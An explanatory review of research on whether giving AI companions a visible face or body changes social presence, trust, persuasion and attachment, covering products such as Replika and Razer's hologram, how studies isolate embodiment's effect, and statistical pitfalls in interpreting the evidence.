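# Does Visual Embodiment Make AI Companions More Persuasive and Harder to Leave?

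## What visual embodiment is and how its effect can be isolated

An AI companion is a conversational AI system designed or used for an ongoing social, romantic or supportive relationship. Some companions are only text in a chat window, but a growing number also have a face or whole body that blinks, moves its lips and gestures while the companion talks. Visual embodiment is any visible face or body that a conversational system has, from a still picture to an animated 3D character. *If I Can See You* (Chen, Zhan and Jin, 2026), an interview study of people with close AI companions, uses "embodiment" in nearly the same sense, for the visible form that shapes how people perceive a companion and engage with it. Researchers call a dialogue system an embodied conversational agent if it has a visible body that communicates through speech, gaze, expression or gesture.

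A visible body could strengthen the user's sense of being with another social being, which psychologists call social presence. It could make people readier to rely on the companion, change their minds when it argues with them, or do what it advises. It could also deepen the emotional bond and make the companion harder to give up. Or the companion's influence could come almost entirely from its words, with its face adding little. The answer matters for how to test companions for safety and how to regulate them, but companies are adding bodies before it is known.

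### The range of bodies

Visual embodiment ranges from a still portrait beside the chat, through an animated face and a full 3D character with limbs and posture, to a physical robot. Augmented reality, which lays computer graphics over a live view of the room, can make the 3D character appear to stand on the user's floor, and a hologram device can display it on a desk. Chen and colleagues count robots such as Pepper and Nao among embodied agents. A robot shares the user's space and the user can touch it, so a finding about robots may not hold for a face on a phone.

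Replika, which the company Luka created in 2017 and which has more than 42 million users by the company's count, covers much of this range in one app. A full rebuild in 2026 brought lifelike 3D avatars and real-time video calls, and Replika's store page offers chat by text, voice call or video. Replika also has an augmented-reality mode, and its help centre recommends using it in a well-lit, spacious area and walking about. On Meta's headsets, the companion looks as though it is in the same room, according to Vodafone's *Replika*, a short guide to the app. Users decide whether to watch their companion move and talk or just to chat by text or speech, the guide notes, so the companion's body is almost an optional setting.

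In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated characters to its chatbot Grok. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025) reported that xAI had launched the first two for paying subscribers: Ani, an anime-style woman offered as a romantic partner, and Rudy, a foul-mouthed red panda.

The hologram comes from Razer, a maker of gaming hardware. Razer's *Meet Project AVA at CES 2026* (2026), published on 7 January, announced a desk companion that appears as a 5.5-inch 3D figure inside a small cylinder with a camera and microphones. Razer planned to ship it in 2026 but now expects early access to begin in early 2027. In October, the interviewer in Multiplayer.it's *Razer Project AVA* (2026) was still asking whether the device would join the firm's earlier prototypes that never went on sale.

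### From a written reply to a moving face

A language model produces text. Everything that makes the text look like a person talking comes from other programs, which usually run in sequence.

In *TANDE*, Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026) built a typical chain of programs for emotional conversations with young adults. The user clicks a button, talks, and clicks again to finish. A small image-recognition program guesses the user's emotion from the webcam picture. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini receives this guess, the recent conversation, and an instruction to be warm and non-judgmental. It returns the words of its reply, with labels for the facial expression and animation to go with them. A text-to-speech service turns the words into audio. Another program breaks the audio into phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech, and looks up the viseme for each one, which is the mouth shape that goes with it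 (closed lips for "m", rounded lips for "oo"). The 3D face has a ready-made deformation for each mouth shape or expression, and the display software turns each of them up or down in time with the sound. Clips of talking gestures, idle movement and emotional reactions animate the rest of the body.

Some systems animate the character even when it isn't speaking. In *ICo3D* (2026), the character keeps blinking while it waits for the user or the server, and its voice and facial animation start at the same instant so that the switch from idling to talking looks smooth. *EmbodiedHead* (2026) attaches a head to a language model and animates it both when it speaks and when the user does, on the grounds that a face that moves only when it is speaking gives no sign of attention.

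Chains are slow because each step waits for the one before. Ahn, Park and colleagues (2026), in *JAVIS*, measured how long several systems took to have both the first sound and the first picture ready. When they attached a face generator called FLOAT to a spoken-dialogue model, the delay was 6.73 seconds if FLOAT waited for the complete spoken reply and 2.09 seconds if it worked in two-second pieces. With InfiniteTalk, a much heavier generator, the delay was 252 seconds. Their own system took 1.27 seconds because it feeds one internal representation to separate voice and face branches, instead of animating the face from finished speech. The face branch works in chunks of five video frames, with each chunk lasting a fifth of a second. It also looks one chunk ahead, since lips begin to shape the next sound before the current one is over.

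The software usually generates the companion's visible body last, so anyone who controls the software can remove the body while the model still composes replies and the voice still reads them out. Razer's companion is a commercial example of this separation. According to the original concept page, *Project AVA*, xAI's Grok supplied the conversation, a separate animation firm helped develop the characters, and the design would accept other language models. On its current page, Razer presents the same companion as a hologram, a character on the computer screen or a text on the phone, and invites customers to change its looks while keeping its memories and personality.

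Joint designs such as JAVIS make the effect of visual embodiment slightly harder to isolate. Hiding the picture is still easy, but comparing JAVIS with the voice-only model from which Ahn and colleagues developed it would also change the voice, because they retrained part of the speech system. An automatic naturalness score rose from 4.20 to 4.29. Delay is a bigger problem. If the voice-only companion answers in one second and the embodied one in seven, the difference in speed could affect participants' responses regardless of what they think of the face.

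### What changes when only the body changes

The causal question is how a person's trust, attachment or choice would differ if the companion had a visible body and everything else about the occasion stayed the same. Nobody can live the same occasion twice, so researchers randomly assign people to different versions and compare the averages. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups roughly alike in everything that existed before the session, including things nobody measured, such as how lonely each person was that week. Alternatively, every participant can try every version, in an order that varies from person to person.

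Randomization makes the groups of people comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the versions they use differ only in embodiment, which is a problem for most comparisons of "avatar versus chatbot". Suppose an experiment randomly assigns people to Ani or to Grok's ordinary text chat. Ani has a body, but also a voice, a flirtatious persona and, according to The Independent's *Musk's AI launches two animated 'companions'*, few safeguards against sexually explicit conversation. Ani's users may also talk aloud while the others type. If Ani's users end up more attached, the experiment has shown that the whole package produces more attachment than text chat does, but not how much of the difference is due to the face. The face could account for all of it or none of it, or could even reduce attachment if it puts people off and the voice more than makes up for it. Such a package is an interface bundle,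 a set of features that change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The remedy is to change one thing at a time. For a talking avatar, four versions of the same companion make a serviceable ladder.

| Version | What the participant gets | What the step from the row above adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Written replies | (starting point) |
| Voice | The same companion, speaking | Voice, and spoken input if the participant now talks too |
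| Voice with still image | The voice plus a motionless face or figure | A visible character |
| Voice with animation | The voice plus a face or figure that moves in time with it | Movement |

Moving from text to voice can change two things at once, because users may speak instead of typing and hear replies instead of reading them. A careful experimenter would have everyone type, or everyone talk, and vary only the replies. The still image has its own row because people may respond to a character's age, sex or good looks, or simply to having something to look at, and none of that requires animation. The ladder measures what a face adds to a voice, but adding a face to a text chat might have a larger or smaller effect. Measuring that effect requires all four combinations of text or voice with and without a face. The same kind of design is needed to learn whether a body multiplies the effect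 of another feature or merely adds to it.

The study by Gedeus and colleagues compared three versions of the same female avatar, so it can test the effect of changing her behavior but not the effect of having an avatar at all. Each of 36 young adults talked to her three times, for about seven and a half minutes on average, about something stressful. In one version she stood idle, looked at the participant and spoke. In another she also nodded while listening and gestured while talking. The third version added murmurs of "mhm". The language model, its instructions and the emotion detector were the same throughout. Average ratings of rapport, empathy and engagement hardly differed between versions. Fourteen people preferred the nodding avatar, 12 the still one and 8 the one that murmured, while 2 noticed no difference.

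Nodding and gesturing made no detectable difference to those ratings in short conversations with a model that was already responding to people's feelings. Gedeus and colleagues suggest that the model's words may have accounted for the ratings. The experiment can't show whether having a visible figure made a difference, because the figure was on screen every time. Two participants said they would rather have had no avatar. The experiment also can't separate the effect of nodding while listening from that of gesturing while talking, because the nodding version added both to the still one. The "mhm" was the only behavior added by itself.

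### Total and direct effects

Even if an experimenter removes every difference except the body, the conversation will still vary. A person who sees an attentive face may confide more, which gives the companion more to respond to. Its replies then become more personal, and the person comes to trust it more. The face caused this added trust in the sense that it wouldn't have developed without the face, but the effect was indirect, because it came through the conversation.

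Both senses are respectable and each has a name. Write *Y* for the outcome, say a trust score, and let it depend on whether there is a body (1 or 0) and on the conversation *C*, which itself depends on the body. With E for the average over people:

Total effect = E[*Y*(1, *C*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *C*(0))]

Direct effect = E[*Y*(1, *c*)] − E[*Y*(0, *c*)]

In the first line, each group has whatever conversation its version of the companion leads to. In the second, everyone has the same conversation *c*, and only the body differs. The direct effect may depend on *c*. For example, a face might help when the companion is consoling someone but be a nuisance when it is explaining a tax form.

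*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes Deskmate, a tool that adds an avatar to a commercial voice assistant without changing the assistant. The participant opens the voice mode of ChatGPT or Grok in a browser tab and shares that tab with Deskmate, which captures the tab's audio. Deskmate measures simple properties of the sound, such as the average strength of frequencies between 120 and 4,200 hertz and how suddenly the loudness rises. It uses these to calculate seven values, including how far the mouth should open, what shape it should take and which of five expressions the face should show. Drawing software then uses the values to display a 3D character, a 2D character or a simple figure. Deskmate never opens the microphone and makes no transcript.

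An experimenter can set Deskmate to show no avatar, a motionless avatar, or one whose mouth moves with the voice. These are the top three versions on the ladder, and the same commercial system holds the conversation in all three. In the edition for online studies, a server assigns each participant at random to one of the versions with the fewest people so far. It shows the avatar only during the conversation, so that the avatar can't influence participants' answers to the first questionnaire and everyone answers the last one on the same screen.

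As Hamada and Gu point out, such an experiment estimates the total effect. Participants talk freely with a live assistant, so if the avatar changes what they say, it also changes how the assistant replies. Using the same model and instructions in every version therefore does not produce the same conversation. The same is true of the study of the nodding avatar.

To isolate the direct effect, the experimenter has to fix the content in advance. Hamada and Gu suggest playing the same recorded audio to everyone, with or without the avatar, so that the words, voice and pauses are identical. But participants can then only listen. A recording cannot respond to what they have just said, and such responses are a good part of what people want from a companion.

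Which effect to measure depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know what will happen if a company gives its text-and-voice companion a face needs the total effect, because nobody outside a laboratory holds the conversation constant. A psychologist testing the idea that people trust faces as such needs the direct effect. Much confusion comes from measuring one effect and drawing conclusions about the other.

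Hamada and Gu have not yet run a study with Deskmate, so it offers an example of a design but no results. Its embodiment is also fairly limited. The character's expressions follow the rhythm of the sound and not its meaning, so it could look happy while discussing bad news. If a Deskmate experiment finds no effect, a character whose expressions fit the words might still have one. Using a commercial service lets participants talk to a current product instead of a laboratory imitation, but the provider can change the voice or the model during the study, and participants bring accounts with different settings and memories of past chats. Randomization keeps those differences from systematically favouring one group, but it doesn't ensure that the results will hold for later versions of the service.

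### Why adjusting for time spent goes wrong

Adjusting for conversation length can undo the randomization if the avatar group and the voice group were free to talk for as long as they liked. Researchers might do this to estimate the direct effect, either by comparing only people who stayed equally long or by controlling for time in a statistical model. An invented example shows how both methods can go wrong.

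Suppose half of the participants are lonely. Lonely participants talk to the companion for a long time whether or not it has a face, and the others do so only if it has one. Suppose also that attachment depends only on loneliness, so the face has no effect on it. Lonely participants score 6 for attachment and the others score 2.

Comparing the groups as randomized correctly shows no difference in attachment, since each group is half lonely and averages 4. Comparing only those who talked for a long time gives the wrong answer, because that includes everyone in the avatar group, with an average of 4, but only the lonely people in the voice group, with an average of 6. The avatar then appears to lower attachment by two points, even though the example assumes it has no effect on attachment. A regression that controls for long or short talk gives the same estimate of minus two.

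Adjusting for time spent is a problem because it is a post-treatment variable, something the avatar itself can change. If the avatar keeps people who would otherwise have left, the people who stay in one group differ from those who stay in the other. Hamada and Gu give the example of how interesting the participant found the conversation, and cite a 2018 paper on the problem by the political scientists Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres. Adjusting for number of messages, amount of self-disclosure or liking for the companion causes the same problem, as does dropping everyone who failed to finish the session, if the avatar affects who finishes. Deskmate's online edition records usage time and how long the AI spoke, so researchers who use it may be tempted to adjust for them.

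Controlling for variables measured before the avatar appears is harmless and often makes the estimate more precise. A loneliness score from the first questionnaire, for example, cannot be a result of the avatar. Time spent talking is a valid outcome, so if the avatar keeps people talking for longer, that belongs in the results as a separate finding.

### Effect sizes, intervals, power and repeated tests

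Even a well-designed experiment gives an uncertain answer, because it tests only a sample of people. One made-up study is enough to introduce the four statistical ideas that come up whenever researchers report such experiments.

Fifty people talk to a companion with an avatar, and fifty talk to the same companion by voice alone. Everyone then rates their trust from 1 to 7. The avatar group averages 4.7 and the voice group 4.4. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average, is 1 in both groups.

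The raw difference is 0.3 points. To compare it with results from studies that used other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation. This gives the effect size, usually written as *d*, which here is also 0.3. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.3, the two groups overlap heavily, so many people in the voice group trust the companion more than the typical person in the avatar group does.

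A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. If the study were repeated many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference about 95 times in 100. In this study, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with an avatar that slightly lowers trust, has no effect, or raises trust a good deal. Because the interval includes zero, researchers would call the result not statistically significant. The corresponding *p*-value is about .14, above the conventional cutoff of .05. This means that if the avatar made no difference, about 14 studies in 100 would still find a gap at least this big.

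The study does not show that the avatar has no effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach significance if an effect of a given size exists. With 50 people in each group and a true effect of 0.3, power is only about one in three, so the study was likely to miss the effect. It would need about 175 people per group to reach the usual target of 80 percent.

The more outcomes researchers measure, the more likely they are to get a false alarm. Suppose they measure social presence, trust, persuasion, compliance and attachment, and the avatar affects none of them. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so with five independent tests the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each *p*-value has to fall below .01. This makes false alarms rarer but real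 effects harder to detect, so researchers have a reason to decide beforehand which outcome matters most.

Ahn and colleagues had 26 people rate videos from their system and its rivals on a five-point scale. For natural movement, their system scored 3.92 ± 0.13 and the version with InfiniteTalk scored 4.02 ± 0.11. These intervals overlap, so the difference is not firm evidence that either is better, although intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is significant. For how well the expression suited the situation, their system scored 3.76 ± 0.16 and the InfiniteTalk version 3.44 ± 0.14. These intervals do not overlap, so the lead is more convincing.

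The nodding avatar result is harder to interpret. A pilot with ten participants suggested a small effect on rapport. Because each person would try all three versions, which removes much of the variation between individuals, Gedeus and colleagues calculated that 22 people would be enough for 80 percent power. They recruited 36 and found no significant differences between the versions in rapport (*p* = .56), empathy (*p* = .49) or engagement (*p* = .26). This is decent evidence against a large effect of nodding and murmuring, but weaker evidence against a small one, since the estimate from the ten-person pilot could easily have been too high. Gedeus and colleagues also acknowledge that a bigger sample might have revealed an effect.

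They also compared women with men on the same three measures. Women rated the avatar higher for rapport (*p* = .026) and empathy (*p* = .007), with no significant difference in engagement. After a Bonferroni correction for three tests, which lowers the significance threshold to about .017, only the difference in empathy remains significant.

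## Whether a face makes software feel like a social partner

People who use a companion app generally know that a program writes the replies, but they can still feel that somebody is there, a feeling called social presence. In *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence*, Biocca, Harms and Burgoon (2003) defined it as the "sense of being with another". In *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, Oh, Bailenson and Welch (2018) use the same definition and add that the feeling depends on how accessible the other's thoughts, intentions and perceptions seem.

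The idea of social presence comes from research on telecommunications. Short and colleagues, who introduced it, treated it as a property of the medium, so a video link would have more of it than a telephone. Oh and colleagues treat it as an experience that the same medium may produce in one person but not in another. They also distinguish it from telepresence, the feeling of being inside the place on the display. Someone wearing a headset can feel strongly that they are in a virtual café and still feel that no one else is there.

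### Anthropomorphism, mind attribution and realism

Three other ideas are often confused with social presence. The first is anthropomorphism, which *Wait for It* (Thaler and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tendency to attribute human qualities, such as emotions or beliefs, to nonhuman things. Someone who calls a jammed printer spiteful is anthropomorphizing it but probably doesn't feel that they have company.

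According to *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans* (Rubo and Neumann, 2025), people may credit artificial characters with the capacity to choose, recognize and remember, but typically not with any experience of their own. The same people can report social presence with these characters, so a user can feel accompanied by a companion while believing that it feels nothing.

Realism describes the character, not the user's response to it. Photographic realism is how much the character looks like a real person, and behavioral realism is how much it moves and reacts like one, for instance by returning the user's gaze. Designers can increase either without making users feel more strongly that somebody is there.

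### Why a face might matter

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically treat computers much as they treat other people, a view called "computers are social actors". In an experiment that Nass published with Moon and Carney in 1999, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave better ratings when the questions appeared on that computer than when they appeared on a different one, just as people soften their criticism of someone who is present.

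On this theory, a few human-like cues are enough to trigger social habits. Language is one such cue, so users should be polite to a text-only companion and respond to it socially in other ways. A face is another cue and might strengthen these responses, but the theory doesn't predict by how much.

In Jim Blascovich's threshold model of social influence, people who believe that a human controls a character respond to it socially even if it is crude. If they believe that a program controls it, they respond socially only when its behavior passes a threshold of realism. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, note that this difference applies to deliberate responses, and that the model predicts the same automatic reactions in both cases. A text-only companion could pass the threshold if its replies were realistic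 enough. A body would help only if it made the companion's behavior more realistic, so a character that smiles at bad news might not help at all.

The evidence on whether people respond differently to a partner they believe is human is mixed. In six of the twelve comparisons that Oh and colleagues list, people felt more social presence with a character they believed a human controlled than with one they believed a computer controlled. The other six found no difference. Zhou and colleagues combined nine studies in which the human and the artificial partner performed equally well. Social presence was 0.28 standard deviations lower with the artificial partner (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.52), a small gap that depended partly on how they handled missing results.

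They also found that people liked artificial partners 0.54 standard deviations less than human ones when the two looked different, but found no significant gap when their appearances matched. Appearance is therefore a plausible cause of the gap, though not a proven one, since the two sets of studies may also have differed in other ways.

Rubo and Neumann raise a problem with much of this research. In 19 of the 20 studies in one meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), researchers deceived participants about who controlled the character. Participants who saw through the deception would have treated the "human" as a program, which would make the human and program conditions look alike even if people respond differently to the two.

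A third theory concerns parasocial relationships, the one-sided intimacy that audiences feel with media figures. When Horton and Wohl described these relationships in 1956, they included radio performers as well as television ones, so a visible face was never essential. The audience needs a consistent character who seems to be addressing them, which a text-only companion can supply. A face could make the character easier to recognize and remember, but an update that changed the face could spoil the effect. The theory only partly fits companions because, unlike radio hosts, they reply to what the user says.

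### Why text might be enough

Skeptics about faces can cite the same politeness experiment, in which people were polite to a computer that had no face. If text alone produces this response, a face may add little. But politeness is a rather superficial social response, as Rubo and Neumann point out, so the experiment doesn't show that text can also produce deeper ones.

Joseph Walther goes further in his work on online communication. In his social information processing theory, he argues that people adapt to whatever medium they have. People who can only write to each other put into words what they would otherwise show with a smile or a tone of voice. They can become as close as people who meet in person, although it may take longer.

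Walther then proposed, in the hyperpersonal model, that text can sometimes produce *more* closeness than meeting in person. The writer chooses what to reveal and has time to phrase it well. The reader doesn't see the awkward pauses or the bored expression and fills in the gaps with flattering guesses, so each person responds to an idealized version of the other.

The reader's half of this explanation applies easily to AI companions. A user who only reads text can imagine whatever face and voice they like, while with an avatar these are already set. The writer's half is less straightforward, because a language model has no bored expression to hide. But the company that writes the companion's persona chooses which traits to present, so something similar may happen.

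In a 2001 study, Walther, Slovacek and Tidwell tested how photographs affected people working together online. Seeing a partner's photograph increased liking between people who had just met but reduced it in long-standing groups. A photograph of a real person can correct a false impression, whereas an avatar is as invented as the user's own mental picture. Still, if a face increases liking early on but reduces it later, a ten-minute experiment will give the wrong idea of how a face affects someone who has used a companion for a year.

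More recent work confirms that a language model can create closeness without a face. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized experiments in which 492 people had structured get-to-know-you conversations by text. When the conversations were emotional, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only if the researchers had labelled the AI as human. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine than actual human conversations* reported that people also formed bonds with partners they knew to be AI, and raised the possibility that the lack of visual and vocal cues had helped the AI. The experiments can't show whether a face would have made a difference, because no participant saw one.

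### The persona effect and early doubts

The first researchers to claim a large benefit from an on-screen character were working on educational software. In *The Persona Effect* (1997), Lester, Converse and colleagues had 100 middle school students use a learning program with an animated character that gave advice, and rate the character for encouragement, usefulness, credibility and clarity. They concluded that a lifelike character, even an inexpressive one, can strongly improve how students perceive the learning experience, and they called this the persona effect.

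Students thought the more expressive characters were more useful and clearer. But "expressive" covered both how a character communicated and the levels of advice it gave, which made the expressive character an interface bundle in the sense used earlier. A character that explains more may well seem more useful for that reason alone.

Other researchers soon had doubts, and in 1998 Van Mulken, André and Müller published *The Persona Effect: How Substantial Is It?* Later, in two experiments with 115 college students, Ryu and Ke found that students rated a character's persona higher when its voice sounded like an instructor's, whatever the character's size on the screen. This suggests that a talking character can owe much of its apparent personality to its voice. It doesn't show that the picture was useless, since making a picture smaller is not the same as removing it.

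### Nowak and Biocca's experiment

*The Effect of the Agency and Anthropomorphism on Users' Sense of Telepresence* (Nowak and Biocca, 2003) compared partners with no image, a less human-like image and a highly human-like image. Participants got to know the partner in a virtual environment and then competed in a scavenger hunt. A computer controlled the partner, but the researchers told some participants that a human did.

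Participants' beliefs about who controlled the partner made no significant difference to social presence, but the partner's image did. The less human-like image produced more social presence than either the highly human-like image or no image. Nowak and Biocca suggest that a very human-like image raises expectations that the partner's behavior then fails to meet.

In this experiment, any image increased *tele*presence, the feeling of being in the virtual place, but only the less human-like image increased social presence. Thaler and colleagues describe the finding about human-likeness, but they first cite the experiment too broadly, as evidence that an image increases social presence compared with no image.

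Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues, in *The Independent and Interactive Effects of Embodied Agent Appearance and Behavior* (2005), found something compatible with the explanation about expectations. The sense of being with the character was lowest when there was a large mismatch between how realistic it looked and how realistically it behaved. (The better-known idea of the uncanny valley, that an almost-human appearance can be eerie, is a separate explanation for why realism might backfire.)

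The characters of 2003 couldn't hold much of a conversation. Peter, West and Riemer (2025) review the research in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* and argue that chatbots built on language models now communicate as well as most people or better. If disappointed expectations were the problem in Nowak and Biocca's experiment, a human-like face may do better when attached to one of these models. The animation could then become the weak point, because it has to match very fluent words.

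### How large the effect is

In their *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of the Inclusion and Realism of Human-Like Faces*, Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) reviewed 46 studies that compared interfaces with and without a visible character, and statistically combined the results of 25 of them. Adding a face explained about 2.5 percent of the variance in people's scores.

This sounds like almost nothing, but variance is a squared quantity and tends to make effects look smaller than they are. The corresponding correlation *r* is the square root of 0.025, or about 0.16. For two groups of equal size, the conversion to standard deviations is

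*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.32

That effect is between small and medium by the usual rule of thumb. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw a face would score higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the face had no effect. A new experiment would need roughly 155 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect this size.

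Yee and colleagues also found significantly larger effects on what people said in questionnaires and interviews than on what they did, such as how well they performed a task or remembered information. They found a larger effect from adding a character than from making an existing one behave more realistically.

The gap between questionnaires and behavior has at least two possible explanations. A face may change feelings more than actions, or participants who see a cartoon face next to a form asking whether the computer felt sociable may guess what the researchers hope to hear. Rubo and Neumann note that such guessing may affect explicit answers more strongly than other measures. It is hard to prevent in research on faces because participants have to see the face for it to work. Either way, 2.5 percent is probably too high for behavior, since it comes from results that include the questionnaires.

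De Angeli concluded that the meta-analysis had failed to support the persona effect, although most researchers in the field went on assuming it was real. De Angeli's conclusion is reasonable for a version of the effect that includes better task performance, as De Angeli's did. It is too harsh if the claim is only that people rate an interface somewhat higher when it has a face.

The review by Oh and colleagues covers 152 studies of social presence. It lists the direction of each result but doesn't calculate an average effect. The table below counts its entries for some simple comparisons relevant to faces and realism.

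| Comparison | Higher social presence | No difference | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture or character present, compared with absent | 5 | 1 | 1 (lower) |
| More photographic realism | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mutual gaze | 5 | 1 | 1 (highest at a middle level) |
| Moving character, compared with a static one | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Counting results this way gives large and small studies equal weight, and a small study may find no difference because it lacks statistical power. Even so, realistic behavior (mutual gaze and movement) usually helped, while photographic realism never did.

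The top row is weaker evidence about AI companions than it looks, because in four of the five studies with a positive result, the picture represented another person, such as the writer of an online review. A reviewer's picture gives the reader information about a real person, which a companion's avatar does not.

Two studies in the review come closer to comparing text, voice and face step by step. Bente and colleagues had pairs of people choose a job candidate together using text, voice, voice with video or voice with an avatar. Social presence was lower with text than with the others, but adding an avatar to the voice did not increase it further. An experiment that compared only text with the talking avatar would have found clearly higher social presence with the avatar, and its results might well have been attributed to the face when the voice was responsible. Qiu and Benbasat tested a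 customer service agent in an online shop and found that neither adding a voice nor adding a 3D avatar made a difference to social presence.

*Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026) is a newer meta-analysis of 165 studies with 54,917 participants, mainly about how customers respond to companies' artificial agents. Agents that produced more social presence had more satisfied, engaged and loyal customers, but the association with psychological well-being was weaker. Appearance worked in combination with other features, including the agent's name, its mode of communication and how flexibly it could interact, so a face is unlikely to add the same amount of social presence to every system.

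They also found that social presence had weaker effects in emotionally charged and long-term encounters, which are the kind companions are built for. So even if a face makes a companion feel more present, the increase may matter less than it would for a shopping assistant. This finding covers social presence from any source, not faces specifically.

### Choosing an avatar and making one

*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) tested whether a picture improves a companion built on a language model. The participants, 162 American adults, chatted with it by text for ten minutes about anything they liked. One group saw no avatar. Another picked one of seven still images of cartoon animals. A third typed a description, such as a wise old owl in reading glasses, and an image generator drew it as a still image in the same style.

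Half of each group talked to a version that kept to one friendly, moderately formal style. The other half talked to a version that tracked their use of small words, such as pronouns and articles, and matched its style to theirs. The experiment could therefore test the effects of the avatar and of mimicry, and whether either changed the effect of the other.

People who made their own avatar reported more rapport than people who picked a ready-made one, with averages of 3.96 and 3.53 on a five-point scale (95 percent confidence interval for the difference 0.07 to 0.79). But neither group differed significantly from people with no avatar (*p* = .52 for the self-made avatar and .18 for the ready-made one). These values imply that the average with no avatar lay between the other two, closer to the self-made one. There is no sign that a ready-made avatar increased rapport, and it may have slightly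 reduced it.

Brandt and Wang count the overall difference in rapport as support for their prediction that an avatar would improve the relationship. That is generous, because the prediction was about having an avatar versus having none, and neither kind of avatar produced significantly more rapport than no avatar. They also measured seven main outcomes, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about .007, and the rapport result (*p* = .013) would no longer be significant.

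The avatar had no significant effect on social presence (*p* = .080) or trust (*p* = .089). The experiment had 162 participants, enough to detect a medium effect but probably too few to detect one as small as the average that Yee and colleagues found, so it is weak evidence against a small benefit from a picture.

Brandt and Wang attribute the difference in rapport to authorship. People value things more when they have put work into them, so someone who has invented an owl may feel that it is theirs. The conversations partly fit this explanation. People with a ready-made avatar were more likely to talk about the AI system itself, as if they were evaluating it, and those conversations tended to have the lowest rapport. But the link between topic and rapport was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

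The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of writing a description from the effect of the image, because people who wrote one also got a different picture, presumably closer to their taste. A cleaner test would be to show each self-made avatar to another participant as well. If only the person who made it felt more rapport, the increase would have to come from making the avatar rather than from the picture.

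The companion's language had clearer effects than its avatar. People found the companion that kept to one style more human-like (*p* = .022) and more satisfying (*p* = .009) than the one that mimicked them. The avatar had no detectable effect on how human-like the companion seemed (*p* = .47). People also rated the companion with the unchanging style as more adaptive (4.14 versus 3.74), even though it was the other one that adapted to them. Brandt and Wang suspect that the constant adjustments made the mimicking version seem incoherent.

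They also predicted that a self-made avatar and mimicry would work best together, but found no significant interaction between avatar and style on any outcome. Detecting an interaction usually takes a much larger sample than detecting a simple difference, so a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

A still cartoon animal is a nearly minimal form of visual embodiment, and an animated human figure that talks and looks back at the user might feel more like a social partner. The finding about authorship may apply to those figures too. If owners feel close to a companion whose looks they can change, such as Razer's, that may be partly because they designed it.

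## Trust in an embodied agent and willingness to disclose

A user can feel that a companion is really there and still not take its word for anything. Trust is the willingness to rely on an agent, based on beliefs about its competence and intentions. Canales, Roble and Neff, in *The Impact of Avatar Stylization on Trust*, use a definition by Mayer and colleagues, who add that the person doing the trusting must be vulnerable, since nobody needs trust when nothing can go wrong. On this account, people trust someone they believe to be able, well-meaning and principled. (Source credibility and therapeutic alliance, the working bond between a helper and a client, overlap with trust but have their own questionnaires.)

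### Stated trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire after the conversation, which records people's stated trust by asking how trustworthy or caring the agent seemed. Reliance is what people do, such as following the agent's recommendation or giving it money to invest. Trust is well calibrated if reliance matches how reliable the system is.

Suppose a companion gives good advice about cooking and poor advice about medicines. A well-calibrated user follows its recipes but checks the doses it suggests with a pharmacist. If the companion gains a face and the user stops checking anything, the user relies on it more but is less well calibrated. A trust questionnaire would show only that the user now thinks better of the companion. To detect the problem, an experimenter would have to make the agent give both right and wrong advice, and compare how often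 people followed each.

Stated trust can also differ from the choices people make. Canales and colleagues asked 66 people to imagine they needed a second opinion on a kidney lump that might be cancerous. Each person interviewed three doctors in virtual reality. Actors had recorded the doctors' answers and movements in advance. One doctor looked realistic, one was a caricature and one was in between, and the researchers varied which doctor had which style. Style made no significant difference to the trust ratings (*p* = .13), but when people chose a doctor, they picked the in-between style more often than expected by chance.

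The evidence for that preference is weak (*p* = .044), the choice was hypothetical, and the characters stood for human doctors, so choosing one isn't quite the same as relying on an AI system. Still, a researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that style didn't matter. The experiment couldn't test whether trust was calibrated, because Canales and colleagues deliberately gave all three doctors good answers.

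### A robot, a peer supporter and a health counsellor

The result most favourable to embodiment comes from a study of a robot. In *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement* (Biswas and Murray, 2026), 71 people played rock-paper-scissors against the humanoid robot Pepper and against Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Pepper scored higher for trust (4.18 versus 3.87), a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. The gap in engagement was about twice as large.

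Pepper's body was only one of many differences between the two opponents. People normally play the game with their hands, and only Pepper could gesture. Participants worried more about privacy with Alexa, partly because it runs in the cloud, and some found Alexa manipulative. Someone who dislikes sending recordings to Amazon might give Alexa a low trust score even if it had a face.

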